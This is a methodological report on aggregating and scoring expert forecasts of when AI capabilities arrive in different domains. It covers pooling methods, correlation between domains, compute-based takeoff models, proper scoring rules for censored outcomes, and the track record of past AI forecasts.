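The best method depends on why the experts disagree. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) when each forecast describes a different possible future, and averaging the quantiles when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same thing.

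They tested this by simulating a disease outbreak among 1,000 people. Two of their four models assumed that immunity fades, and two that it lasts. When the models predicted the total number of cases, which depends heavily on immunity, the linear pool beat the average of quantiles in 84% of simulated outcomes. Immunity hardly affected the number of cases in the peak week, and for that prediction the average of quantiles won 54% of the time. It won 71% of the time when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

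AI forecasters disagree in both ways. Two people who extend the same trend but measure its doubling time slightly differently are making noisy estimates of one date, so averaging their dates is reasonable. But two people have different theories if one thinks automated AI research will soon produce capable robots and the other thinks robots must wait for decades of data collection. If either is right, the date halfway between their forecasts is wrong. The linear pool is therefore the safer choice for most long-range AI forecasts.

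Evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two averages have the same mean but that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower forecast. Quantile averaging did better on professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found across 49 studies of expert judgement that averaging quantiles gave the most informative forecasts but made them less accurate. In 28 of the studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that these forecasts were statistically accurate. Cooke's result is probably the better guide to AI, where forecasters get less feedback and disagree more than economists forecasting next year's inflation.

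*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) describes earlier work showing that the linear pool is underconfident on yes-or-no questions, meaning that its probabilities are on average too close to 50%. This happens when experts know different things. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two experts each find separate evidence that raises their probability to 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so someone who had both would put the odds at 16 to 1, or about 94%. The linear pool and the average of log-odds both give 80%. Some methods correct for this by *extremising*, which means pushing the pooled probability towards 0% or 100%.

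Extremising, which moves the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, is risky for AI forecasts because most experts have seen the same benchmark results and company announcements. If two experts both reach 80% from the same evidence, the combined forecast should also be 80%. Even a linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities, can be overconfident when the experts are overconfident and think alike, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

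Averaging log-odds is also disputed. Its supporters like that it gives real influence to a well-informed expert who says 0.1%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and can't tell whom to trust, should say 5.5%. That is correct if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be. A practical problem may settle the dispute for large surveys. Adamczewski could not apply the method to the 2023 survey of AI researchers because many of them answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can decide the result.

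He used the median instead, which gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability at each date or the median date at each probability. He had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it can hide a split. If 51 experts say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 49%. A survey that finds two camps should report both, whichever average it uses.

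### Different weights for different domains

Giving every expert the same weight in every domain seems wasteful, because a robotics engineer probably knows more about plumbing robots than about accounting software. Suppose the engineer sees a 30% chance that robots will be able to do plumbing by 2035, and an accountant sees a 60% chance. With equal weights, the pooled forecast is 45%. If the engineer gets three times as much weight, it is 37.5%. For accounting forecasts, the accountant could get the larger weight.

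Simple averages are hard to beat, which is an argument against weighting forecasters differently in each domain. Howerton and colleagues describe equal weights as surprisingly robust in many fields, including some forecasts of infectious disease. Choosing better weights requires a record of past accuracy, and a separate record for each domain takes years to build. Job titles are a weak substitute because specialists may be too optimistic about their own field. Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each date requires no record. When Howerton and colleagues added an extreme model to their simulation, dropping the extremes improved the linear pool's forecast of peak cases in 69% of outcomes.

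Weighting experts differently for each event can also produce impossible forecasts when one event requires another. For example, a reliable product that reads scans can't exist before a system has passed a basic test of reading them. Suppose expert X gives the test a 60% chance by 2028 and the product 50%, while expert Y gives them 30% and 10%. If Y has three quarters of the weight for the test and X has three quarters of the weight for the product, the pooled forecast is 37.5% for the test and 40% for the product. Each expert's forecasts are consistent, but in the pooled forecast the product is more likely than the test it depends on. Domains or thresholds linked this way should share one set of weights.

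### First arrival, last arrival and share

Once each domain has a pooled curve, the next operation is to combine the domains. If n domains are independent, the chances for the last and first arrivals are

P(all by t) = F₁(t) · F₂(t) · … · Fₙ(t)

P(at least one by t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) · (1 − F₂(t)) · … · (1 − Fₙ(t))

The expected share of domains in which AI capabilities have arrived is the average of the domains' probabilities, whether or not the domains are related. It is therefore the only one of the three quantities that a forecaster can calculate without a joint distribution.

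In the invented example of accounts, scans and plumbing, the probabilities of arrival by the end of 2040 were 95%, 85% and 50%. If the domains are independent, the chance that all three have arrived by then is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.5, or 40%, so the median date for all three is later than plumbing's median of 2040. In general, the median for the whole list can't be earlier than the latest domain median, because the list isn't complete until its last domain arrives.

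The error grows with the number of domains expected at about the same time. If twenty independent domains each have a 90% chance of arriving by some date, the chance that all of them arrive by then is only 12%. People who picture each task separately may miss this, which could contribute to the 69-year gap between the survey's dates for all tasks and for all occupations.

### How correlation changes the answer

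Suppose each of five domains has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The table shows the results for three degrees of dependence among them. For the last row, each domain's arrival date has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of two years.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Move as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five by 2030 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 50% |
| At least one by 2030 | 96.9% | 83.3% | 50% |
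| Expected arrival share in 2030 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Median date for all five | Spring 2033 | Summer 2032 | End of 2030 |

The probability that all five domains arrive by 2030 varies by a factor of 16 across the three columns, although each domain's forecast stays the same. Correlation bunches the dates together, which makes the first arrival later and the last arrival earlier. The expected share of domains that arrive by 2030 is 50% in every column, but the actual share can be further from 50% when correlation is higher. Its standard deviation is 22 percentage points if the domains are independent, 34 with a correlation of 0.5, and 50 if they move as one.

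The middle column uses a normal model, in which each domain gets a score

X_d = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · e_d

Here Z is an influence that all domains share, such as the amount of money going into AI, and e_d is luck that affects only domain d. Both are drawn at random from the same bell curve, centred on zero. The correlation ρ sets how much the shared influence matters. If a domain's capability has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, it arrives by then when the domain's score is above zero.

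When ρ is 0.5, the two parts have equal weight, so a domain arrives if e_d is greater than −Z. The five values of e_d and the value of −Z are then six independent draws from one bell curve. All five domains arrive if −Z is the smallest of the six, four arrive if it is the second smallest, and so on. Since −Z is equally likely to have any of the six ranks, each number of arrivals from none to five has a chance of exactly 1/6. An expected share of 50% therefore doesn't mean that about half of the domains are likely to arrive.

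A computer can do the same for domains with different curves. It draws Z and the e_d values at random, converts each score to a percentile, and reads the matching date from that domain's curve. It records the first date, the last date and the share, then repeats this thousands of times.

Choosing ρ is the hard part. AI models' scores on text-based tests mostly rise together, but that doesn't show how closely arrival dates are correlated. Asking forecasters how likely one arrival is if another happens gives more direct evidence. Under the normal model, if two domains each have a 50% chance and ρ is 0.5, the chance of one given the other is 67%. The engineer in the survey example gave accounts a 50% chance by 2028 and scans a 40% chance by 2033, and her answers implied a 28% chance of both, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5.

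Knowing the chance that each pair of domains arrives still doesn't determine the chance that all five do. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that automated research speeds up everything, in which case each domain independently has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030. Otherwise each has a 30% chance. The overall chance for each domain is again 50%, and the chance that both domains in any pair arrive is 33%, almost the same as in the normal model with ρ = 0.5. But the chance that all five arrive is now 20%, compared with 16.7% in the normal model. A forecaster who has a particular shared cause in mind should describe it as a scenario and give probabilities within each scenario, because a single correlation can't represent it properly.

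### Pool the experts first or combine the domains first?

The order in which forecasts are combined, across experts first or across capabilities first, can matter as much as the correlation between capabilities. Suppose one expert gives each of two capabilities a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, and another gives each of them 10%. Both experts think the capabilities are independent.

| Order | First step | Result for both arriving |
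|---|---|---|
| Combine domains, then pool experts | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | (81 + 1) / 2 = 41% |
| Pool experts, then combine domains | (90 + 10) / 2 = 50% for each domain | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |

The 25% is lower because pooling first ignores that the same expert was optimistic about both domains. If the first capability arrives, the optimist was probably right, so the second becomes more likely too. In the first calculation, the chance of the second given the first is 41 / 50, or 82%. The two domains are strongly related in the pooled forecast, even though neither expert thinks they are, because we don't know which expert to believe.

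Forecasters should therefore normally calculate the milestone's probability from each expert's answers and then average the results. This assumes that the experts disagree about something that affects both domains, such as the general pace of progress. If their disagreement were unrelated noise in each domain, 25% would be more accurate. When an expert is optimistic about both capabilities, the optimism probably has a common cause, although two experts are too few to be sure.

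The expected arrival share under the linear pool is 50% in either order. The order does matter when averaging log-odds, but here pooling each domain first gives the higher figure. It gives 25% again, while averaging the log-odds of 81% and 1% gives 17%.

Combining each expert's forecasts first requires every expert to answer about every domain. If each person in a survey covers only four of twenty domains, the organisers have to pool the forecasts for each domain first and add the correlation between domains afterwards. They can estimate that correlation from people who answered about the same pair of domains, by checking whether those who gave early dates for one also gave early dates for the other.

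### Models with a spread of task difficulty

Some researchers assume a distribution of task difficulty instead of forecasting each domain separately. Their models calculate the share of tasks that AI can do as computing power grows. The date they forecast for full automation then depends on what they assume about the hardest tasks.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighted by economic value. His model measures progress in *effective compute*, which counts both computing power and better algorithms. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do the last tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do the first 20%. The model interpolates between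 those two points.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take four years. Davidson expects growth to speed up, because partly capable AI automates some hardware and software research and attracts more spending. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his prediction as about three years, which would require average growth of about 22-fold a year. AI can do the last tasks soon after the others because the gap is finite and AI that can already do the easier tasks helps to close it. "100%" here covers only cognitive tasks, which excludes most plumbing work, for example.

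Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, uses the same idea of a gap. Between the start of the gap and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (1 − log₁₀(M / C) / G)

Here C is the effective compute available, M is the amount needed for full automation, G is the size of the gap in powers of ten, and f₀ is the share of tasks AI can already do. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same share of tasks, so the last 10% requires the same proportional increase as any other remaining 10%. With f₀ at 20% and a gap of 10,000 (G = 4), each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points.

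Epoch chose this straight line for simplicity, and the model can use other curves. Users set M and G. A larger M delays full automation, and a larger G spreads automation over more growth in compute. *GATE* doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks or routine from non-routine ones, and it doesn't account for new tasks that appear along the way.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) compare several assumptions about the hardest tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the computing a machine needs to perform them. They assume that the complexity of the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, task complexity has no upper limit. Machines take over a constant 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so full automation never comes.

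In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, task complexity has a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power. They assume that full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and five in the other, based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. A fourth scenario mixes the two kinds of distribution. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains, for example because of laws or customs. In the simulation of this scenario, wages collapse at first but start growing again around the ninth year. In the two AGI scenarios, they collapse and stay low compared with output.

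Early progress may not show which assumption is right. In a hypothetical case, AI can do 20% of tasks today. Under the straight-line assumption, that share rises by 20 percentage points a year, as *GATE* would imply with a gap of 10,000 and tenfold annual growth. Under the long-tail assumption, the share of tasks AI can't do halves every two years.

| Years from now | Straight line | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
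| 1 | 40% | 43% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 95% |
| 12 | 100% | 99% |

The two curves are almost identical for the first two years, with the long-tail curve slightly ahead after the first. But one curve reaches full automation in the fourth year, and the other never does.

These models also assume that a single quantity determines which tasks AI can do, which is the "move as one" case, so they can't account for surprises in a particular domain, such as the difficulty of freeways for driverless taxis. A forecaster could allow for such surprises by using one of these models for the shared influence Z and adding a separate random term for each domain.

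A milestone slightly below 100% is much less sensitive to the hardest tasks. In the comparison above, AI reaches 95% of tasks under both forecasts, but this takes just under four years on the straight line and eight on the long tail.

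## How should forecasts by domain be scored?

Organisers should use a score that forecasters can't improve by misstating their beliefs. They should score the domains where the capability has not arrived as well as those where it has, and separately test beliefs about how progress in different domains is correlated. Even so, twenty domains may provide little more evidence than two about whether a forecaster has the overall pace right.

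### Three scores that reward honesty

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the capability arrived by the date in question and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (p − y)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the capability arrives and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is

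q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%. The absolute difference between p and y is not a proper score. With the same belief, she would expect a difference of 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so she would score better by claiming certainty.

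The *logarithmic score* is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also lowest when p equals q. It differs from the Brier score mainly for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a capability arrives after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score suits dangerous capabilities, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. The Brier score is safer for surveys in which many people answer 0% or 100%.

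Both scores need a fixed date. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) covers the whole curve F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ T})² ds

Here T is the arrival date, and 1{s ≥ T} is 0 before arrival and 1 from then on. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes this score as the Brier score added up over every possible date. An honest probability gives the best expected Brier score at each date, so an honest curve gives the best expected total. The score is in years if time is measured in years. A forecaster who names a single date scores the number of years she was off by. If she instead spreads her probability evenly over four years and the capability arrives at the midpoint, she scores a third of a year.

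Proper scores can still rank two flawed forecasters differently. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated when 10,000 products would fail and scored five imaginary forecasters. One had limited information and used it correctly, while another knew more but expected failures too late. The forecaster with less information had the better CRPS (0.949 against 1.001), but the one with more had the better logarithmic score (1.429 against 1.858). Organisers should therefore choose the score before anyone knows the outcomes.

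### Counting the domains that have not arrived

Some capabilities will not have arrived by the day of scoring. Each of these is a *censored outcome*, meaning that its arrival date is known only to be in the future. Leaving these domains out because they have no date to compare with the forecast rewards people who predict that everything will come early.

Suppose AI capabilities in ten domains each have a 20% chance of arriving by the scoring day, and two of them do. An accurate forecaster said 20% for each, and an overconfident one said 90%.

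| Mean Brier score | Said 20% | Said 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The two domains that arrived | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| All ten domains | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The same thing happened in the product simulation when Taggart and colleagues scored only the 21% of products that had failed within four months. A forecaster who systematically predicted failures too early beat one who had the same information and gave correct probabilities, by 0.237 to 0.315.

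Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found a similar effect with extreme events. They made one forecast deliberately far too high, and its average error across all cases was four times that of the best possible forecast. On only the highest 5% of outcomes, however, its average error was slightly smaller. They point out that the press attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis. We should also be cautious about attributing such ability to people who predicted a famous AI breakthrough until someone has checked their predictions of breakthroughs that did not happen.

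The remedy is to score every domain, but to compare the curve with the outcome only up to the scoring day, τ:

CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ T})² ds

If the capability has not arrived, this score is the area under F² up to now, so the penalty for a forecaster who expected it early grows with every year it doesn't arrive. Statisticians call this a *threshold-weighted* score because it gives full weight to dates before a threshold and none to later ones. In the simulation, with a cut-off at six months, the correct forecaster beat the early one by 0.232 to 0.275. Taggart and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology also apply the method to flood and wind forecasts that cover only a limited time ahead.

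The logarithmic score has a version for censored outcomes too. It uses the forecaster's probability density at the arrival date if the capability has arrived, and the probability of a later arrival, 1 − F(τ), if it has not. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proved that this score is proper.

They also showed that a reasonable-looking score can easily fail. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version of the CRPS that stops at the scoring day for events that have not happened but covers the whole curve for those that have. A forecaster can exploit this by raising her probability of arrival to 100% just before the scoring day. If the capability has arrived, she avoids any penalty for doubts about later dates. If it has not, the jump adds almost no penalty because it comes so late. To prevent this, the score has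 to stop at the scoring day for both kinds of outcome.

A cut-off also makes it possible to score people who think a capability may never arrive. Without one, a forecaster who gave "never" a 20% chance would get an infinite CRPS as soon as the capability arrived, because her curve would stay 20 points below 100% forever.

Many forecasters give only a median date. Organisers can score it by replacing any forecast or arrival date after the scoring day with the scoring day, then measuring the gap between the two. If a capability has not arrived by the end of 2030, a median of 2028 is off by two years, and medians of 2040 and 2060 are both off by zero for now. Taggart and colleagues proved that no comparable method exists for averages, which depend on how far the late dates fall after the scoring day.

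No score can test the part of a forecast that lies beyond the scoring day. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that two years of following patients can't check a five-year risk without extrapolation. The ranking of forecasters can also change with the cut-off date, since an early cut-off hides much of the error of someone whose dates are too late. In the product simulation, the forecaster who expected failures too late beat the less informed one with a cut-off at six months but lost to him with a cut-off at twelve.

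Organisers should fix the scoring days in advance. If they score whenever AI is in the news, or if a testing group drops a benchmark because no system is close to passing it, the reason observation stops is related to the arrival date, which distorts the results. Jonkers and colleagues warn that this distortion generally can't be detected from the data alone.

### Three driving forecasts

Suppose that in January 2020 two forecasters, Mara and Tom, each gave probabilities that by the end of 2025 members of the American public would be able to ride in a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat, under each of three conditions.

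| Condition | By the end of 2025 | Mara | Tom | Mara's Brier score | Tom's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry city streets | Arrived | 60% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Freeways | Arrived | 60% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Snow | Not arrived | 60% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | | | 0.227 | 0.060 |

Driverless service on dry city streets arrived in October 2020, when Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix area, or in February 2022 if only dense cities count. Freeway service arrived on November 12, 2025, only seven weeks before the deadline, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo first offered freeway rides only to some customers, starting with those who had opted in to new features, so a question that required access for everybody might have had a different answer. Service in snow had not arrived.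 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Waymo was still citing its test miles when an ice storm approached Atlanta in January 2026.

Tom wins because he distinguished the easy condition from the hard one. Mara was closer on the share of conditions that would arrive. She expected 60% and Tom expected 53%, while the true figure was 67%. Scoring only the share would have ranked Mara above Tom, which is the wrong order for anyone who wanted to know which conditions would come first.

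An in-service rule counts a capability only while it is in use. It would not have changed these scores at the end of 2025, because Waymo was still running freeway rides, according to its *2025 year in review* (2025). Suppose instead that Mara and Tom had given the same probabilities for service on November 30, 2026. By then Waymo had withdrawn freeway rides in every market while continuing on city streets, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Under this rule, both forecasters' freeway scores would rise from 0.16 to 0.36, and their means would become 0.293 for Mara and 0.127 for Tom.

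This calculation treats snow as a "no", but an unreported ride in snowy Denver could make that wrong. If snow were a "yes" on that date, Mara's mean would be 0.227 and Tom's 0.393, and she would win. So the question needs a rule for unconfirmed cases, and forecasters should see that rule before they answer.

A single deadline also ignores timing. Mara and Tom tie on freeways because both said 60% by the end of 2025, but their curves could have been quite different on the way there:

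| Chance of freeway rides by the end of | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Sum of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Tom | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.37 |

The sums are a rough version of the CRPS, with one step per year. Tom does better because he expected freeways to come late in the period, as they did.

### Testing beliefs about dependence

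Averaging the domain scores tests each domain's forecast separately, so it can't test whether a forecaster was right about how the arrivals are related. Suppose two forecasters each give five domains a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. One thinks the domains are independent, and the other uses the normal model with a correlation of 0.5. Both will get the same mean Brier score, 0.25, whatever happens.

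The simplest way to tell the two forecasters apart is to score them on two more questions, whether all five capabilities arrive and whether at least one does. The independent forecaster gives these probabilities of 3.1% and 96.9%, and the other gives 16.7% and 83.3%. The table shows the sum of each forecaster's Brier scores on the two questions.

| Outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
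| All five arrive, or none | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| One to four arrive | 0.002 | 0.056 |

If the correlation is 0.5, the independent forecaster will average 0.314 and the other 0.278. Jonkers and colleagues used a similar score to test forecasts of whether an intensive care patient would meet either of two definitions of kidney injury within 6, 12 or 24 hours. With twenty domains, "all" and "at least one" may be too predictable to be useful, so organisers could instead ask about "at least five", "at least ten" and "at least fifteen".

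Statisticians also have scores for the whole joint distribution. The *energy score* extends the CRPS to several dates at once:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the list of actual dates, X and X′ are two lists drawn independently from the forecaster's joint distribution, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists. E means the average over many draws. Replacing every date after the scoring day with the scoring day itself handles censored dates.

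The energy score's weakness is that it mixes errors about dependence with errors about individual dates, and the date errors can easily dominate. In the five-domain example, where each arrival is coded as 1 and each non-arrival as 0, wrongly assuming independence raises the expected energy score by less than 3%, from 0.741 to 0.761. The same mistake raises the expected combined score for the "all" and "at least one" questions by 13%. But the combined score also varies more by chance, so it isn't a more powerful test. Organisers would need about 40 independent sets of five domains with the energy score, or about 50 with the two questions, for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. The two questions are preferable mostly because anyone can understand them and see which belief was wrong.

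The *variogram score* looks at the gaps between domains:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The variogram score compares the actual gap between each pair of dates with the gap the forecaster expected. The organisers choose the weight w for each pair and the power p, often 0.5, to which the gaps are raised. Because the score uses only gaps, once every capability has arrived, a forecaster whose dates are all ten years too late can do as well as one whose dates are right. A second score is therefore needed for the dates themselves. The variogram score and the energy score can also miss differences that matter. In one simulation in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), neither could distinguish two forecasts of extreme events, although scores weighted towards the extremes could.

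### How much can twenty domains prove?

Tom's win over Mara is weak evidence. Even if Mara's 60% had been exactly right for every condition, and the conditions were independent, Tom would still have had the better score 24% of the time. More domains would help, but not by much if they tend to arrive together. When n outcomes all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is as informative as that of

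n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With twenty domains and a correlation of 0.5, this *effective sample size* is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between outcomes | 20 domains | 100 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.33 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Going from 20 domains to 100 adds almost nothing at the higher correlations, because a shared cause, such as an investment boom, affects them all. The formula uses the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes, which is lower than the normal model's ρ. For domains with a 50% chance each, a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to an outcome correlation of 0.33.

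These figures apply to estimating an average, such as whether a forecaster is too optimistic overall. Twenty domains can provide far more information about the order of arrival. Suppose one forecaster gives higher probabilities than a rival in ten domains and lower ones in the other ten, always by the same amount. An investment boom then helps her in ten domains and hurts her in ten, so its effects cancel out. Comparing their Brier scores is as informative as using n / (1 − ρ) independent outcomes, which is 40 for twenty domains with a correlation of 0.5. Forecasts by domain are therefore much better for identifying who understands the differences between domains than who has the right date for AI as a whole. To test beliefs about the overall pace, organisers should repeat the exercise over several periods instead of adding more domains.

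### Weights, gaps and a baseline to beat

If some domains matter more, the overall score can be a weighted average. It stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on the outcomes. Organisers should publish the weights before the forecasts come in, because choosing them later can decide the winner. In the version of the driving example where snow is a "yes", Mara wins with equal weights, but Tom wins if city streets get more than 4.3 times the weight of snow. Someone could easily justify that ratio by the number of trips people take in each.

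The COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a useful model for running such a comparison. From April 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to collect weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. The teams predicted cases, hospital admissions and deaths in a common format, and the Hub scored their forecasts with an approximation of the CRPS. Scoring forecasts across many states and weeks raised some of the same problems as scoring them across many domains.

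One problem was that some teams skipped weeks or covered only some states. A plain average would favour a team that had skipped the hard forecasts. The Hub's evaluators therefore compared each pair of teams only on the forecasts both had made, and took the ratio of their mean scores. They then took the geometric mean of each team's ratios to get a single score.

This corrects for difficulty, but a forecaster can still gain by skipping some conditions. If Tom had left out freeways at the end of 2025, his mean Brier score would have fallen from 0.060 to 0.010. Mara's mean on the two remaining conditions is 0.26. The ratio of his score to hers would also have improved, from 0.26 to 0.04, because he would have dropped the one condition on which they scored the same.

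Another approach is to fill each gap with a baseline forecast. With a baseline of 50%, Tom's missing freeway answer would score 0.25, and his mean would be 0.090, worse than if he had answered. Under a proper score, a forecaster who trusts her own probability never expects to gain by skipping a question and taking the baseline's score. These adjustments are unnecessary when a survey assigns domains at random, because forecasters then don't choose which ones to skip.

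The baseline also shows whether the forecasters have added anything. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) describes the *skill score*, which measures a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast. For scores whose best value is zero, it is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

Measured against a baseline that assigns 50% to every forecast, which scores 0.25, Mara's skill at the end of 2025 is 9% and Tom's is 76%. That baseline is easy to beat. The Hub used a harder one, which predicted that the coming weeks would resemble the latest week, with a spread based on past changes. Quite a few teams' models failed to beat it.

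For AI, the equivalent baseline is a simple trend. Suppose the time horizon in some domain is 40 hours at the end of 2026 and has been doubling every four months, so the trend reaches 160 hours at the end of August 2027. If the errors in past extrapolations of that length had a standard deviation of four months, the baseline gives a 50% chance of reaching 160 hours by then and 84% by the end of December. Where no trend exists, the baseline could use the share of similar capabilities that have arrived in a typical year. Organisers should publish the baseline alongside the forecasts so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

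The Hub had a large advantage over anyone forecasting AI because it usually learned the number of deaths within weeks. It could therefore score thousands of forecasts in a year, with hardly any censored outcomes. A forecast that robots will be able to do home plumbing by 2040 may take 14 years to score in full.

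## How accurate have forecasts of AI by domain been?

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve at mathematics far more slowly than it did. They have both overestimated and underestimated its progress in programming, and the few scored forecasts about robots were too optimistic. Forecasters have predicted the order in which AI would master tasks somewhat better than chance, but the evidence comes from small samples, and judges had to settle unclear cases themselves.

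### The tasks of 2016

In 2016, machine learning researchers in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimated when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared their median answers with what AI could do by early 2023. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. His 90% interval for the true number ran from 7 to 15.

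The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if they had placed every task 1.5 times further in the future, and to 0.26 if they had placed every task 1.5 times closer, so they judged the overall pace well.

The total was accurate because errors in different domains cancelled out. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Their median date for AI writing a good high-school essay was 2026, but chatbots could do it by the end of 2022. Their median date for a robot folding laundry as well as a shop assistant was about 2022, but none could when Levermore checked. Their largest error, which became clear only later, was about proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. They expected this to take AI about 43 years, and it took about ten.

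Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives dates for individual tasks from the same survey. It lists six that came later than the experts' median and six that came earlier, mostly by small margins. AI won at top-level poker in 2019, the year the experts expected. By Asterisk's assessment, AI could explain its own moves in a computer game in 2022, four years early. AI had not yet worked out the laws of physics in a virtual world, which the experts expected in 2026. The even split is limited evidence that the forecasts were unbiased, because a task with a median date after the count could be included only if it arrived early.

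Both sets of results depend on who judged them. After readers disputed some of his rulings, Levermore changed his rulings on two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining game moves, and the Brier score worsened to 0.21. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* suspected that the good result was luck. Researchers in a later round had predicted that several milestones were about five years away, and ChatGPT reached some of them within months.

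### Mathematics came early again and again

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their first predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
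|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double, but the odds grew almost 14-fold. The score passed 50% three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

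The miss was this large partly by chance, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the same forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic. But forecasters with a strong record also underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid one such group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

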